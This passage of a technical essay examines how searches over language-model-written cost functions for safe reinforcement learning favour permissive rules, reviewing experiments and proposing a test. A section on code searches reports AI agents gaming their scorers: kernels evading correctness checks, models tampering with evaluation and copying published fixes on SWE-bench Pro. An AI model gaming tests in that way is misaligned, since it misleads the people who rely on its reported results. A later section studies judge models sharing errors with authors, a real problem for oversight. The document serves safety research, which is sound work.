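In other words, there are two policies for which switching from one to the other improves the result under one reward function and worsens it under the other. If no such pair of policies exists, the two reward functions are *unhackable*.

Skalse and colleagues prove that this standard is very demanding. They consider all the policies an agent could follow, including those that choose actions at random with fixed probabilities. If two reward functions are unhackable on this set, either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. This is because a policy's return is a linear function of how often it visits each state and takes each action. When two linear functions differ in direction, some small change in those frequencies always raises one and lowers the other.

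A prohibition fits this framework approximately if the true objective is R − λ·c_true, where R is task return and λ > 0 sets how heavily a violation counts. The fit is only approximate because a hard budget isn't a reward function of this kind. Any useful rule changes which policy is better for at least some pairs of policies, so task return ranks policies differently from the true objective and is a hackable proxy for it.

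The same holds for R − λ·c_k when the candidate c_k has errors that change the ranking of even one pair of policies. Over the full set of policies, no class of slightly wrong cost functions is safe to optimise without limit. Skalse and colleagues mention constrained reinforcement learning as a possible alternative to maximising a reward, but a constraint written by a language model is itself a proxy.

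The outlook is better for the last stage of the search, which compares only the K policies that training produced. Skalse and colleagues prove that non-trivial unhackable pairs always exist for any finite set of policies that don't all behave alike. Whether task return is safe to use depends on which policies are in the set. It is safe with only C's and D's policies, because the detour has a higher return than standing still and is also better under the rule. With A's policy added, return ranks one pair in the wrong order. Among policies that all keep the rule, the one with the highest return is the best, but return can't establish which policies keep it.

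Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and stress that a hackable proxy will not necessarily lead to hacking, since training may never reach the policies that make it hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) also finds the definition too restrictive and argues that a good one should count a policy as hacking when its true reward falls below a set threshold. For prohibitions, the budget d provides a natural threshold, so a policy has hacked its cost function if its reported cost is within d but its true cost is not.

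### Where the argument weakens

The inequality V(c_1) ≥ V(c_2) holds for every task, but it allows ties, and it compares the best possible policies rather than the ones training finds. How much a permissive program gains in practice depends on the task and the training.

Some violations also reduce task return. If a collision ends the episode or damages the robot, the robot loses the reward it would have earned afterwards. Suppose that the direct route in the example ends in a crash half the time and that a crash earns nothing. The route's average return falls from 10 to 5, so A's robot switches to the closer pass, which earns 8 but still breaks the rule. Return now discourages crashing, but if the robot can pass at 0.2 m unharmed, return gives it no reason to keep to a limit of 0.3 m. This effect helps little with rules that add a margin to a physical danger or protect someone other than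 the robot.

On other tasks, the safe route also earns the highest return. If the detour earned 12, then A, B and C would all lead to it, and only D would do worse. Choosing by return would be harmless on that task, but it would give no reason to prefer C to A. The difference between A and C would appear later, when somebody reused the chosen program to train a robot in a different layout. In standard safety benchmarks, safe behaviour earns less than unsafe behaviour. In the car task of Ji and colleagues, for example, the agent that ignored cost earned more than twice the return of the one that respected it.

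Imperfect training adds noise to the comparison, so a permissive program can lose by chance. Ma and colleagues note that the same reward function can perform very differently under different training settings, and the same is presumably true of cost functions. In the route example, if each measured return had an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1, B would still beat C about 92% of the time. The noise would have to be large for the correct program to win often, and it would also make return a worse guide to over-strictness.

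Training errors may also be systematic. A cost that rises gradually as the robot approaches an obstacle could steer it away from places where it would get stuck, and so help it learn the task sooner. A stricter program could then reach a higher return than a lax one in the same training time. This effect matters most when a search scores policies before they finish training, as in Wang and colleagues' method, which stops training after a set number of rounds. It seems unlikely to reverse the general bias towards permissive cost functions. In He and colleagues' experiments with AutoCost, for instance, the learned safety margin reduced violations but lowered the task return.

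The most serious exception is training with a penalty instead of a budget. Wang and colleagues subtract the generated cost from the reward and train with a standard algorithm, so a robot may break the rule whenever the gain exceeds the penalty. The proof about budgets no longer applies, and its conclusion can fail, as the table shows. It gives the task return, excluding the penalty, of the behaviour each robot would choose if any flagged route in the example incurred a single fixed penalty.

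| Penalty for a flagged route | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 10 |
| 12 | 10 | 8 | 6 | 0 |

With a penalty of 12, the results match those for a budget of zero. With a penalty of 5, D's robot takes the direct route, even though D is the strictest of the four programs. D flags all three routes to the goal, so the penalty doesn't favour any of them, and the direct route still has the highest return after the deduction (10 − 5, against 0 for standing still). With a penalty of 3, even the correct program produces a robot that drives straight past the hazard, because the detour would reduce its return by 4.

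A still ties or wins in every row, since no penalty can raise the task return above the highest value that any policy can achieve, but other programs now tie with it. When the cost is a penalty, choosing by return favours any program that does not change what the robot does, including programs that flag exactly the right states but penalise them too lightly.

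## What do experiments show about this bias?

Most of the evidence comes from experiments on reward functions, not cost functions. In several of these, a search or training run raised its score while the behaviour got worse in a way the score did not measure. These experiments support the argument about permissive cost functions, but none tests it directly.

### A score that ranked the failing reward first

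In the closest case, *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) used Eureka to write rewards for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, and then tested the policies on the real robot. The robot had to run forward at 2 m/s along a 5-metre track. The fitness score that ranked the rewards depended only on forward speed in simulation.

Ma and colleagues modify Eureka because its search tends to favour reward programs without safety terms, such as a penalty on motor torque. Without these terms, a policy can often score higher in simulation by over-exerting the robot's motors or moving unnaturally. The argument about permissive cost functions is the same, except that the missing part is a prohibition rather than a safety term. Ma and colleagues offer this as motivation, but they do not count how often a program with safety terms lost to one without.

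To remedy this, they changed the prompt. Originally they had asked only for a forward speed of exactly 2.0 m/s. They added that the policy would run on a real robot, and asked for a steady torso at a height of 0.34 m, smooth leg movements and joints within their limits. The full method also uses *domain randomisation*, which means training in many versions of the simulator that differ in properties such as friction and mass, so that the policy can cope with differences between simulation and reality.

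| Reward search | Domain randomisation | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Eureka | No | 1.83 | 0.0 |
| With safety instruction | No | 1.70 | 1.21 |
| Full method, average | Yes | not comparable | 1.66 |
| Full method, best | Yes | not comparable | 1.83 |

Plain Eureka is best compared with the safety-instructed reward without domain randomisation, because the safety instruction is the only planned difference between them. The full method also changes the training, so the reward's contribution can't be isolated from its results. Its best result is also the highest of 16 configurations, chosen after tests on the real robot, so the average of 1.66 m/s is the fairer figure.

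In simulation, plain Eureka's policy was the faster of the two, at 1.83 m/s against 1.70 m/s. On the track it fell face-first at the starting line, because it had learned to run on three feet with a hip dragging along the ground. The simulation score for each step is exp(−(v − 2)²/0.25), where v is the forward speed, so running steadily at those speeds gives scores of 0.89 and 0.70. A search that included both rewards as candidates would therefore have kept the one whose policy failed on the track.

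Even so, the experiment tests the prompt, not the selection rule, because both searches ranked their candidates by the same score. A test of the rule would rank the same candidates in two ways and compare the winners. *DrEureka* also reports only one final reward for each prompt, so the comparison is weak evidence of how often a search goes wrong like this.

The two reward programs show what the instruction changed. Plain Eureka's final reward is a sum:

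exp(−(v − 2)²/2) − 0.25 · |a_t − a_(t−1)| − 0.25 · ‖ω‖

Here a_t is the action at step t and ω is the robot's angular velocity. The last two terms discourage jerky movement and rotation, so the search kept some safety terms. But no term covers the torso's height, its orientation or the joint limits.

The safety-instructed reward is the product of five factors: speed, height, orientation, joint limits and smoothness. The joint-limit factor is 0 whenever any joint leaves its range, which makes the whole reward for that step 0. The factor therefore works much like a prohibition, because no speed can make up for the violation, whereas a gain in speed could outweigh a penalty if the terms were added.

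Selection by score is a threat mainly to safety terms that lower the score. In another task, the same robot had to balance on a yoga ball and was scored on the number of steps it stayed on. The prompt again included safety instructions. In a printed exchange, GPT-4 first gave the term for smooth actions a weight of 0.1 and then raised it to 0.5, and the final program uses 1.0. Smooth movement presumably helps the robot to balance, so the safety term and the score favoured the same behaviour.

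More recent searches, with a much stronger language model, have also produced harmful behaviour with high scores. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares six published search methods and two new ones on 21 simulated tasks, with Claude Opus 5 writing every reward. One policy for scratching a patient's itch earned at least 75% of the benchmark's own reward, called the *reference reward*, but at one point pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kN of force, enough to cause severe pain. The reference reward includes terms for contact force, but it is a total over 1,000 steps, so a policy can score well despite a few dangerous steps.

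Two of the paper's authors also rated video clips of the policies. On two tasks in which a simulated humanoid had to walk or crawl, 9 of 67 policies earned more than 75% of the reference reward, and the raters judged all nine unnatural. Hand-scripted policies that hopped backwards or rocked in place earned similar rewards, so the problem was the reference reward, not the learning algorithm. Two raters are too few to settle what counts as natural, but the result for the force on the patient's arm does not depend on their ratings.

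The same paper tests whether repeated rewriting brings a reward program closer to the reference reward. It measures this with EPIC distance, which is 0 when two reward functions lead to the same best policies. Across four search methods and ten manipulation tasks, the distance fell significantly over five rounds in only 1 of 40 cases and rose significantly in 10. This matters little for reward code, whose purpose is to train a good policy, but a cost function has to represent the rule correctly. These results give no reason to expect that searching for higher scores will make a cost function more accurate.

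### What stronger optimisation does to a flawed score

Older experiments show what happens when the function stays the same and the agent gets better at exploiting it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, built nine flawed reward functions in four simulated settings: road traffic, the response to COVID, blood-glucose control and the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each of these proxy rewards, then scored them on the intended reward. In the main experiments, they varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the setting.

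With five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew, and in four of these five it fell suddenly because the agent switched to a different kind of behaviour. In one traffic simulation, for example, the agent controlled some of the cars joining a motorway, and its proxy was the average speed of all cars. Agents with small networks learned to merge, which slowed the other traffic slightly. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road. The people in those cars never reached their destinations, but the average speed rose because most of the traffic no longer had to slow down.

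Five of the nine proxies resemble a permissive cost function, because they weaken a penalty or leave it out. Two of these, a weak penalty on lane changes and a COVID reward that ignored the political cost of restrictions, lowered the true reward as the networks grew. The other three did not, although one of them, a weak penalty on jerky movement in Riverraid, lowered the true reward when the agent trained for longer. A weak or missing penalty therefore does no damage in some tasks, at least at the levels of optimisation that Pan and colleagues tried.

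General agreement between the proxy and true rewards did not prevent the damage. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between the two over 30 trajectories per agent and found it positive, often strongly so, in every setting except the motorway example. A candidate cost function could also agree with the rule on most trajectories but fail on the ones a capable agent seeks out. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey that covers language models, describes a similar pattern, in which a high proxy score reflects real quality early in training but not later.

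A cost search optimizes something different, since it keeps the learning algorithm fixed and chooses among flawed cost functions. But the sudden failures still matter in practice, because a search may train small policies for short periods to save computing time. A permissive cost function could look harmless with these policies and fail only when somebody uses it to train a more capable agent.

Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad policies without access to the true reward. Their detectors compare a policy's actions with those of a *trusted policy*, which people have checked and found acceptable. They tested three detectors on five sets of 10 to 23 policies. In the best result, a detector had an 88.9% chance of giving a bad policy a higher alarm score than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing. But each detector fell below 60% on at least one set. The best detector varied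 from set to set, so someone without labels would not have known which to use. The trusted policy is itself a kind of label, because a person had to approve it.

### When the ranking depends on the training

People made similar mistakes before language models wrote rewards. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) reports how the teams behind eight papers on self-driving cars said they had designed their reward functions. All eight teams had adjusted the functions by trial and error until the learned policy satisfied them.

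Booth et al. (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, ranked reward functions by how well the resulting policies did on the true task metric. They then changed the learning algorithm, its learning rate or its discount factor, and ranked the functions again. The rankings from different setups were largely uncorrelated. In a separate study, they gave 30 experts a reward design task and found that the experts also overfitted their rewards to the training setup.

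These rankings used the true metric, so even a trusted score may identify the best function for only one way of training. In a search for cost functions, this instability adds to the bias towards permissive programs. Retraining the leading candidates with different settings would reveal any that did well only because of their original settings, but it would not catch a permissive one, since candidate A from the hazard example would tend to do well in every setup.

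Booth et al. also found that the experts tended to judge how good each state and action was relative to the others, although a learning agent maximises the total reward over a whole trajectory. Rewards that look sensible individually can therefore add up to favour the wrong behaviour.

The same mistake can occur in cost functions whenever the budget is above zero. Suppose a designer considers passing a hazard at 0.05 m ten times worse than passing it at 0.25 m, and sets the costs at 1 and 0.1 per step. Both numbers seem reasonable, but a budget of 25 allows the robot to stay at 0.25 m, inside the forbidden zone, for 250 steps. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes comparing a reward function's ranking of sets of trajectories with a person's ranking. This could reveal errors in the totals, provided the person's stated preferences are accurate.

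### Code searches that exploited their scorer

The clearest recent examples of a search exploiting its score come from ordinary software. In February 2025, Sakana AI presented a system that combined a language model with evolutionary search to write faster kernels, the small programs that run on graphics processors. The company claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times, but outside analysts could not verify them.

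*Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) quotes the company's explanation that the search had found a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana AI then strengthened the evaluation to close many of these loopholes.

Other groups have reported the same kind of failure in kernels written by language models. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* lists several patterns from a public benchmark. Some programs called an existing library instead of doing the work themselves, and some contained a new kernel but never ran it. Others did nothing and exploited how the evaluation code read their output from memory. The lab revised both the tasks and the tests.

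In another case, a kernel passed all the defensive checks used by the start-up Wafer. Wafer's engineers became suspicious only because the result looked implausible. The kernel crashed on a newer version of the graphics software. The engineers then added a check that repeated runs produce the same output.

Language-model agents working on single programming problems, without an outer search loop, also exploit their scorers:

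- GSO, a benchmark for making code faster, now uses GPT-5 to look for cheating. According to *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, models had tampered with the evaluation, tailored code to the test inputs and removed features to fake a gain.
- On SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software bugs, an audit by the coding-tool company Cursor found that 63% of one model's successful solutions had retrieved the published fix instead of working it out. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, reports that scores dropped sharply once the company blocked the project's history and restricted internet access.
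- In a small replication published by BlueDot Impact, a language-model judge classed all ten runs of OpenAI's o3 model on one task as exploiting the scorer. The author did not check the judge against a large set of human labels.

The fixes all rely on knowing what a correct solution looks like. *EvilGenie* (2025), a benchmark built to study such cheating, holds back about 30% of each problem's test cases, up to ten, without telling the agent. Code that only memorises the visible tests then fails the hidden ones. For a cost function, the equivalent would be a hidden set of violation labels, which is missing here.

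Wafer's engineers also had some idea of what speed was plausible, but a search without labels has no such reference point for task return because V(c_true) is unknown.

Cost functions also make exploitation easier. A faulty kernel has to pass a check that somebody else wrote, but a cost function is itself the check, so a wrong threshold is enough to raise the return. Neither the language model nor the robot has to find a flaw in the evaluation software.

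### The missing experiment

The most direct test would take one set of machine-written cost functions, change only the score used to select among them, and count true violations. No published experiment of this kind has been found. AutoCost always used the true cost to select its networks, so it offers no comparison with other scores. Results for whole systems such as E2CFD and PROCO can't isolate the effect either, because they also depend on the prompts and the training method.

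The closest existing design compares two search methods for reward code, ERA-U and ERA-S, from *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*. They differ only in the signal that ranks the candidates. ERA-U uses a vision-language model's rating of how fully the policy completed the task, while ERA-S uses the reference reward. Across the 21 tasks, ERA-S ranked first of the eight methods and ERA-U second. The comparison shows that researchers can vary the ranking signal alone, but it measured the benchmark score, not the number of broken rules.

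A version for cost functions could work as follows.

1. Choose 20 rules whose violations a simulator can count exactly, and write each as a sentence. Remove the counter from the code given to the language model. Some rules should differ from the benchmark's own, for example by setting a limit of 0.3 m where the benchmark uses 0.2 m, so that the model can't simply recall the answer.
2. Generate 16 cost functions for each rule. Train three policies on each, with the same algorithm and budget throughout. Record the true cost, but keep it out of the search.
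3. Apply several selection scores to the same 16 candidates: task return, reported cost, any proposed substitute for labels, and a random pick. Return subject to the true budget serves as the upper limit.
4. Measure the winners' returns and true violations in new runs, including some in unfamiliar layouts. Reusing the runs that decided the selection would flatter the winners.

All the policies exist before selection, so a difference between two winners can only come from the scores. Researchers could also use the same data to select from random subsets of 2, 4 or 8 candidates and check whether the winner by return breaks the rule more often as the number of candidates rises. The average for a random pick should stay the same. If the winner by return broke the rule no more often than a random pick, the bias would probably be too small to matter for these rules.

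The rules should include some that lower the robot's return when followed and some that do not, because the effect should be strong only for the first kind if the argument is right. The number of rules matters more than the number of runs, since 16 programs for one rule may all share the same mistake. If the candidate with the highest return had more violations than a randomly picked one on 15 of the 20 rules, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 4% of the time.

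Testing rewriting requires a second experiment, because the winner of each round affects the next prompt. Each score would need its own complete searches, repeated several times, as with ERA-U and ERA-S. The first experiment needs only 20 × 16 × 3 = 960 trained policies, whereas the main comparisons in *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* took more than 50,000.

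## Can a language model write the missing score?

A score made only from returns and reported costs can't identify the correct cost function, because none of those numbers depends on what the rule forbids. A language model can read the rule, so a score it writes could in principle do better. Several groups have tried this, mostly for reward functions. The one group that tried it for cost functions also gave the model the benchmark's cost code.

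### How E2CFD scores cost functions

In the cost design problem of *E2CFD*, the fitness score F equals the task return if a policy stays within budget and a large negative number if it does not. Other safety requirements need other formulas. To avoid designing each one by hand, Wang and colleagues ask the language model to write F from the task description and the safety requirement.

The search then goes through five steps:

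1. **Generation.** The model receives the task description, the safety requirement and the environment's original reward and cost functions. It writes several new cost functions. Wang and colleagues add some imperfect ones written by people, so that the starting set is not too poor.
2. **Filtering.** A syntax test removes programs that don't run. A person reads the rest and rejects any that clearly contradict the requirement.
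3. **Early evaluation.** A standard learning algorithm trains a policy on each remaining function, stops after a preset number of rounds, and passes the policy to the scoring function.
4. **Weighting.** The model sees the results and gives each cost function f_i a score s_i. The normalised scores become weights in a combined function, f_w = s_1·f_1 + … + s_K·f_K.
5. **Updating.** Another policy trains on f_w. If it scores better than the best so far, f_w becomes the new best function and goes into the next prompt.

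The first step introduces information about true violations, because the original cost function already defines what counts as a violation in the benchmark. The model can copy a hazard threshold from that function instead of working one out from a sentence. The person who reviews the code adds more information at the second step. A careful reviewer might notice, for example, that candidate A in the hazard example never flags anything.

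The third step is harder to assess because Wang and colleagues do not print the two model-written scoring functions they tested or list their inputs. If the functions used the simulator's count of hazard entries, the search had violation labels. If they used only task return and each candidate's own cost, the search was biased towards permissive programs. The weights in the fourth step depend on the same results.

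E2CFD is therefore closer to AutoCost than to a search without labels. It looks for a cost function that trains better policies under a rule somebody has already coded.

Its weighting step does have one advantage over picking a single winner. Suppose the four hazard candidates receive weights in proportion to their policies' returns of 10, 8, 6 and 0. A gets 0.42, B 0.33, C 0.25 and D 0. A never flags a state, so its large weight adds no cost. The combined function assigns a cost of 0.58 to the direct route, 0.25 to the closer pass and 0 to the detour.

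If training multiplies these charges by a penalty above 8, the robot takes the detour, as the rule requires. With C alone, a penalty above 4 would be enough. The permissive candidates weaken the correct one's effect but don't remove it, so the result depends on whether the penalty is large enough to compensate. The fifth step then brings back the original problem, because it keeps the combined function with the highest score.

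### What E2CFD's results show

Wang and colleagues tested the method on one navigation task from Safety Gym. A small robot starts at a random position and drives to a goal, while the hazards stay in fixed places. Each agent trained for a million steps, and each experiment used three random seeds. The results below include plain PPO, which ignores safety. Hazard exposure is the average number of exposures to a hazardous area per episode.

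| Method | Scoring function | Evaluation | Task completion | Hazard exposure | Training time (PPO = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | none | late | 100% | 22.0% | 1.00 |
| E2CFD | first | late | 100% | 0.0% | 1.60 |
| E2CFD | first | early | 100% | 2.3% | 1.08 |
| E2CFD | second | late | 86.7% | 1.3% | 1.79 |
| E2CFD | second | early | 100% | 3.9% | 1.11 |

All four versions of E2CFD reduced exposure far below PPO's level, but task completion alone would not reveal this. Four of the five methods, including PPO, tie at 100% completion, and the method with the lowest completion rate has the second-lowest exposure. Breaking the tie by training time would select PPO, whose robot entered hazards most often. These rows compare finished systems rather than candidates from one search, so they illustrate the selection problem without testing it. Task return might also have separated some of the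 tied methods.

Choosing between scores that a model writes is a further difficulty. In the table, the first scoring function with late evaluation led to full completion and no hazard exposure, while the second did worse on both. Wang and colleagues suggest trying different scoring functions to suit different needs, but they could see that the first was better because they had counted the exposures. A user without that count would need another score to choose between the two.

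With three seeds and no error ranges in the table, the differences between 1.3%, 2.3% and 3.9% could be noise. The fixed layout is a bigger concern, because a cost function could do well by penalising the particular places where these hazards stand and would then fail in a different layout. The experiments also include no search with equal weights or with a score written by a person, so it is unclear how much the model's scores contributed.

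### LEARN-Opt: metrics from a task description

Ma and colleagues' feedback prompt for Eureka instructs the model to rewrite a reward completely if success rates stay near zero, which assumes that somebody can measure success. Cardenoso and Caarls (2025) aimed to remove this assumption in *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks*. Their system, LEARN-Opt, searches for reward functions rather than cost functions, but its experiments isolate the effect of the score from the rest of the search better than the E2CFD experiments do.

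In Cardenoso and Caarls's LEARN-Opt, the user supplies a written description of the system and a one-sentence objective. A language model writes eight reward functions, and LEARN-Opt trains a policy on each and records its states and actions. The model then builds several analysers to judge the policies. For each analyser, it proposes a numerical metric that fits the objective, then writes Python code to compute the metric and a second program to rank the policies by it. In the main experiments, three analysers, each with one metric, chose the best reward function by majority vote. The model then revised the winner, and the search repeated this for five rounds.

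Cardenoso and Caarls compared LEARN-Opt with Eureka on five simulated tasks, using the small model gpt-4.1-nano and ten runs of each search. They also ran a version of LEARN-Opt with their own metrics in place of the model's. The table gives results for policies trained with four new random seeds, measured by the human-written metrics.

| Task and measure | Original reward | Eureka: best run, average | LEARN-Opt: best run, average | LEARN-Opt with human metrics: average |
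|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, squared angle error × 1,000 (lower is better) | 4.80 | 4.52, 5.02 | 3.40, 5.59 | 6.88 |
| Quadcopter, distance from target (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.34, 0.54 | 0.39, 0.75 | 0.46 |
| Ant, forward speed | 7.04 | 7.82, 5.55 | 8.07, 5.30 | 7.01 |
| Humanoid, forward speed | 5.79 | 5.90, 3.99 | 5.42, 4.46 | 4.53 |
| Cabinet, share of steps with drawer open | 0.36 | 0.26, 0.07 | 0.52, 0.15 | 0.16 |

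LEARN-Opt's best run beat Eureka's on three of the five tasks, although the uncertainty ranges overlap in most cases. The average run of either method did worse than the original reward on every task. Cardenoso and Caarls conclude that a user should run the search several times and keep the best result. But they used their own metrics to pick the best of the ten runs, so the headline results depend on a trusted score even though LEARN-Opt doesn't use one during each run.

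The last column shows the results when human metrics replace the model-written ones. The change raised the average Ant speed from 5.30 to 7.01 and brought the quadcopter much closer to its target. It made little difference on two other tasks and gave a worse average on Cartpole. So a trusted score can still help a good deal, even when the objective is as simple as running forward.

None of the five objectives or human metrics concerned safety. This matters because almost everyone would measure "run forward as fast as possible" by the robot's speed, which the system description lists among the observations, whereas the natural metric for a prohibition is the number of steps that break the rule, and a program that counts them is itself a cost function.

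The judge could then have any of the candidates' faults. Suppose a judge counts violations in the hazard example and picks the highest-return policy with none. It will pick the policy of whichever candidate applies the rule the same way: C's if it uses the correct limit of 0.3 m, B's if it uses 0.1 m, D's if it uses 0.6 m, and A's if it never flags anything.

### Judges that read code or trajectories

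Some systems described as using a language-model judge do not have one. *The End of Reward Engineering* (Su, Sun and Yu, 2026) says that the CARD system uses the language model to judge whether behaviour matches the objective. However, *A Large Language Model-Driven Reward Design Framework via Dynamic Feedback* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced CARD, states that the system's evaluator makes no language-model queries.

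The evaluator instead compares recordings of successful and failed attempts. It divides each attempt's reward by its length, since failed attempts often last longer. A reward function is *order-preserving* if the lowest average among the successes exceeds the highest among the failures. In practice, Sun and colleagues accept a reward whose ordering accuracy passes a threshold of 0.8. CARD saves a lot of computation by skipping training for any revised reward that fails this test, but the test needs a trusted record of which attempts succeeded.

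A similar test for cost functions would need a record of which trajectories broke the rule. Task success can't replace that record. In the hazard example, the direct route reaches the goal and standing still does not, so a test based on success would require the direct route to have the lower cost. The correct program gives that route the higher cost, so it would fail the test.

*Auto MC-Reward* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) uses an actual language model as a judge, in the game Minecraft. It gives GPT-4 three roles. A designer writes the reward code, a critic reviews it before training, and an analyser reads the last 32 frames of failed trajectories and suggests changes. The critic checks whether the code matches the designer's stated reasoning, meets the requirements and takes account of the game's details. If the code fails, the designer revises it, up to three times.

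The critic can catch a kind of mistake very close to candidate A's. After an agent dies in lava, the designer may add a penalty for "magma", although the game's name for the block is "lava". The program runs without an error, but the penalty never applies. The results below come from a task where the agent searches for diamonds underground.

| Roles in use | Deaths | Escapes from lava | Success |
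|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | 58.2% | 30.4% | 35.1% |
| Designer and critic | 49.3% | 40.7% | 40.5% |
| Designer and analyser | 47.8% | 64.8% | 43.1% |
| All three | 45.2% | 70.0% | 45.2% |

The critic improved every measure, with or without the analyser. This is encouraging because GPT-4 was checking code it had written itself. However, the experiment covered only one task, and it measured the agent's results, not how many errors the critic found or missed.

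The analyser had the larger effect on lava, but the game made its task easier because an agent that falls into lava dies and the attempt fails. The analyser also detected when a penalty for seeing lava led the agent to stare up or down and stop exploring. Both problems showed up in failed trajectories. A robot that reaches its goal after passing 0.2 m from a hazard has not failed, so an analyser given only failed trajectories would miss the violation.

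The model can also write programs, called critics, that compare trajectories. *R*, the modular reward search by Li and colleagues described earlier, has several critics vote on the labels. The vote removes mistakes that only one critic makes. If most of the critics get the rule wrong in the same way, the vote produces a wrong label with high confidence.

Vision-language models can also compare behaviour directly. According to Cardenoso and Caarls, RL-VLM-F asks such a model which of two images better matches a written goal, then learns a reward from the answers. LLM4PG turns numerical trajectories into written descriptions and asks a language model to compare them. Either method could judge which behaviour better obeys a prohibition, but a single image can't show whether a robot has exceeded a speed limit or touched lava for the fourth time.

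The video-based score of Lee and colleagues avoids this limit. Their system breaks an instruction into subtasks, and the model scores each one from 0 to 1 for every recorded trajectory. In each round, the system selects the reward with the highest average score. On the package-pushing task, the robot's success rate reached 100% early in the search, while its score for following the instruction was still 0.30 because it was leaning on the box with its torso. Later rounds raised that score to 0.68, an improvement that success rate alone could not have guided because it was already at its maximum.

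Two details of this method would cause trouble for a prohibition. The first is that it averages the subtask scores. The package instruction has seven subtasks, so a policy that scores 1 on six of them and 0 on "maintain contact" averages 0.86 and beats a policy that scores 0.8 on all seven. A score for a prohibition should instead depend on the worst result, so that good results elsewhere can't make up for a violation.

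The other is that the judge can see numbers from the candidate's own code. In one printed analysis, the model cites the reward program's values for hand contact to support its verdict on the robot's grip. In a cost search, candidate A's log would show no violations, and the judge might take this as evidence that the robot had behaved well. A judge of cost functions should therefore see the recording without the candidate's output.

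### How accurate are these judges?

Few of these projects measured how often their judges were right. Cardenoso and Caarls did so for LEARN-Opt, using 150 sets of results from three tasks to check how often the analysers' choice of reward matched the choice based on human metrics. Accuracy rose as analysers were added, though not significantly beyond three, and fell when each analyser used more metrics.

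In their main experiments, Lee and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate each video four times, but they do not compare these ratings with human ones in the main text. Repeating a rating reduces random variation but doesn't help if the model misunderstands the instruction each time.

Tests of general-purpose judges give some idea of the error rates. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga et al., 2025) tested whether vision-language models could pick the better of two answers. The best models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, were right 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much stronger models have since replaced both, and comparing answers about images is a different task from watching a robot for violations, so the figure is a poor estimate of how well a current judge could do with a clear rule and a good recording.

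When violations are rare, even an accurate judge may not reliably show which policy is safer. Consider a judge that correctly classifies 95% of the states that break a rule and 95% of those that don't. It reviews 1,000 steps from a policy that never breaks the rule and 1,000 from one that breaks it 10 times. On average, it flags 50 states for the first policy and 59 for the second. If its errors are independent, the difference between the two counts has a standard deviation of about 10, so the unsafe policy will often look safer.

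Longer recordings would solve this problem if the errors were independent, but they would not correct a judge that misses every pass at 0.2 m. The optimiser's curse also applies, because a search for the policy with the best rating will tend to pick one whose violations the judge missed.

### When the author and the judge make the same mistake

The main objection to all these methods is that the model that judges a cost function may misread the rule in the same way as the model that wrote it. The most important measure is therefore how often the judge accepts faulty cost functions, which overall accuracy can hide. If 5% of cost functions are faulty, a judge that accepts all of them is 95% accurate but detects no faults.

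Language models share many of their mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same architecture had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and architectures differed.

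Shashwat Goel and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025). They measured how much models' mistakes overlap beyond what their accuracy alone would produce. Language-model judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, and mistakes became more similar as models became more capable.

Neither paper examined cost functions, and both tested models older than today's best, so their figures don't give the chance that a judge will approve a faulty cost function. But they do make it unreasonable to multiply the author's and judge's error rates as if their errors were independent. If an author misreads 20% of rules and a judge misreads 10%, both would misread the same 2% of rules if their errors were independent. If the judge misreads only rules that the author also misreads, both misread the same 10%, and the judge could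 miss half of the author's mistakes.

One reply is to use different models as author and judge. This should remove some errors, especially those that one model often makes and others do not. Findings by Elliot Kim and colleagues suggest that the benefit is smallest between the most capable models, which people would most want to use. Existing experiments provide little evidence about this approach. Lee and colleagues used one model to search and another to evaluate, but both came from the same company. In one experiment, Cardenoso and Caarls used gpt-4.1-nano to write rewards and the larger gpt-4.1-mini to evaluate them. This was the only combination to find a successful reward for the humanoid, but the larger model may simply have been a better judge.

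A second reply is to give the judge different information. Candidate A's mistake came from converting a distance into a lidar reading. A judge that receives the distance in metres, or a video with a scale drawn on the floor, doesn't need to do that conversion. This seems more promising than changing the model because it removes the cause of the error.

A judge can't catch a misreading of the rule that it shares with the cost function's author, even if the two use different sensors. For example, "Stay at least 0.3 m from a hazard" could refer to the hazard's centre or its edge. If the hazard has a radius of 0.2 m, a robot 0.4 m from the centre obeys the rule when distance is measured from the centre but breaks it when distance is measured from the edge. If the author and judge both assume the centre, they will agree that the robot is safe. Su and colleagues discuss ambiguous instructions and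 propose studying how much rewording them changes the generated code. They suggest critic models, formal verification and human approval as safeguards, but give no data on how well any of these work.

Another, more basic doubt is whether a scoring function is any easier to write than the function it scores. Hazra and Sygkounas call this a chicken-and-egg problem for Eureka, since anyone who could design a good fitness function could probably design a good reward too.

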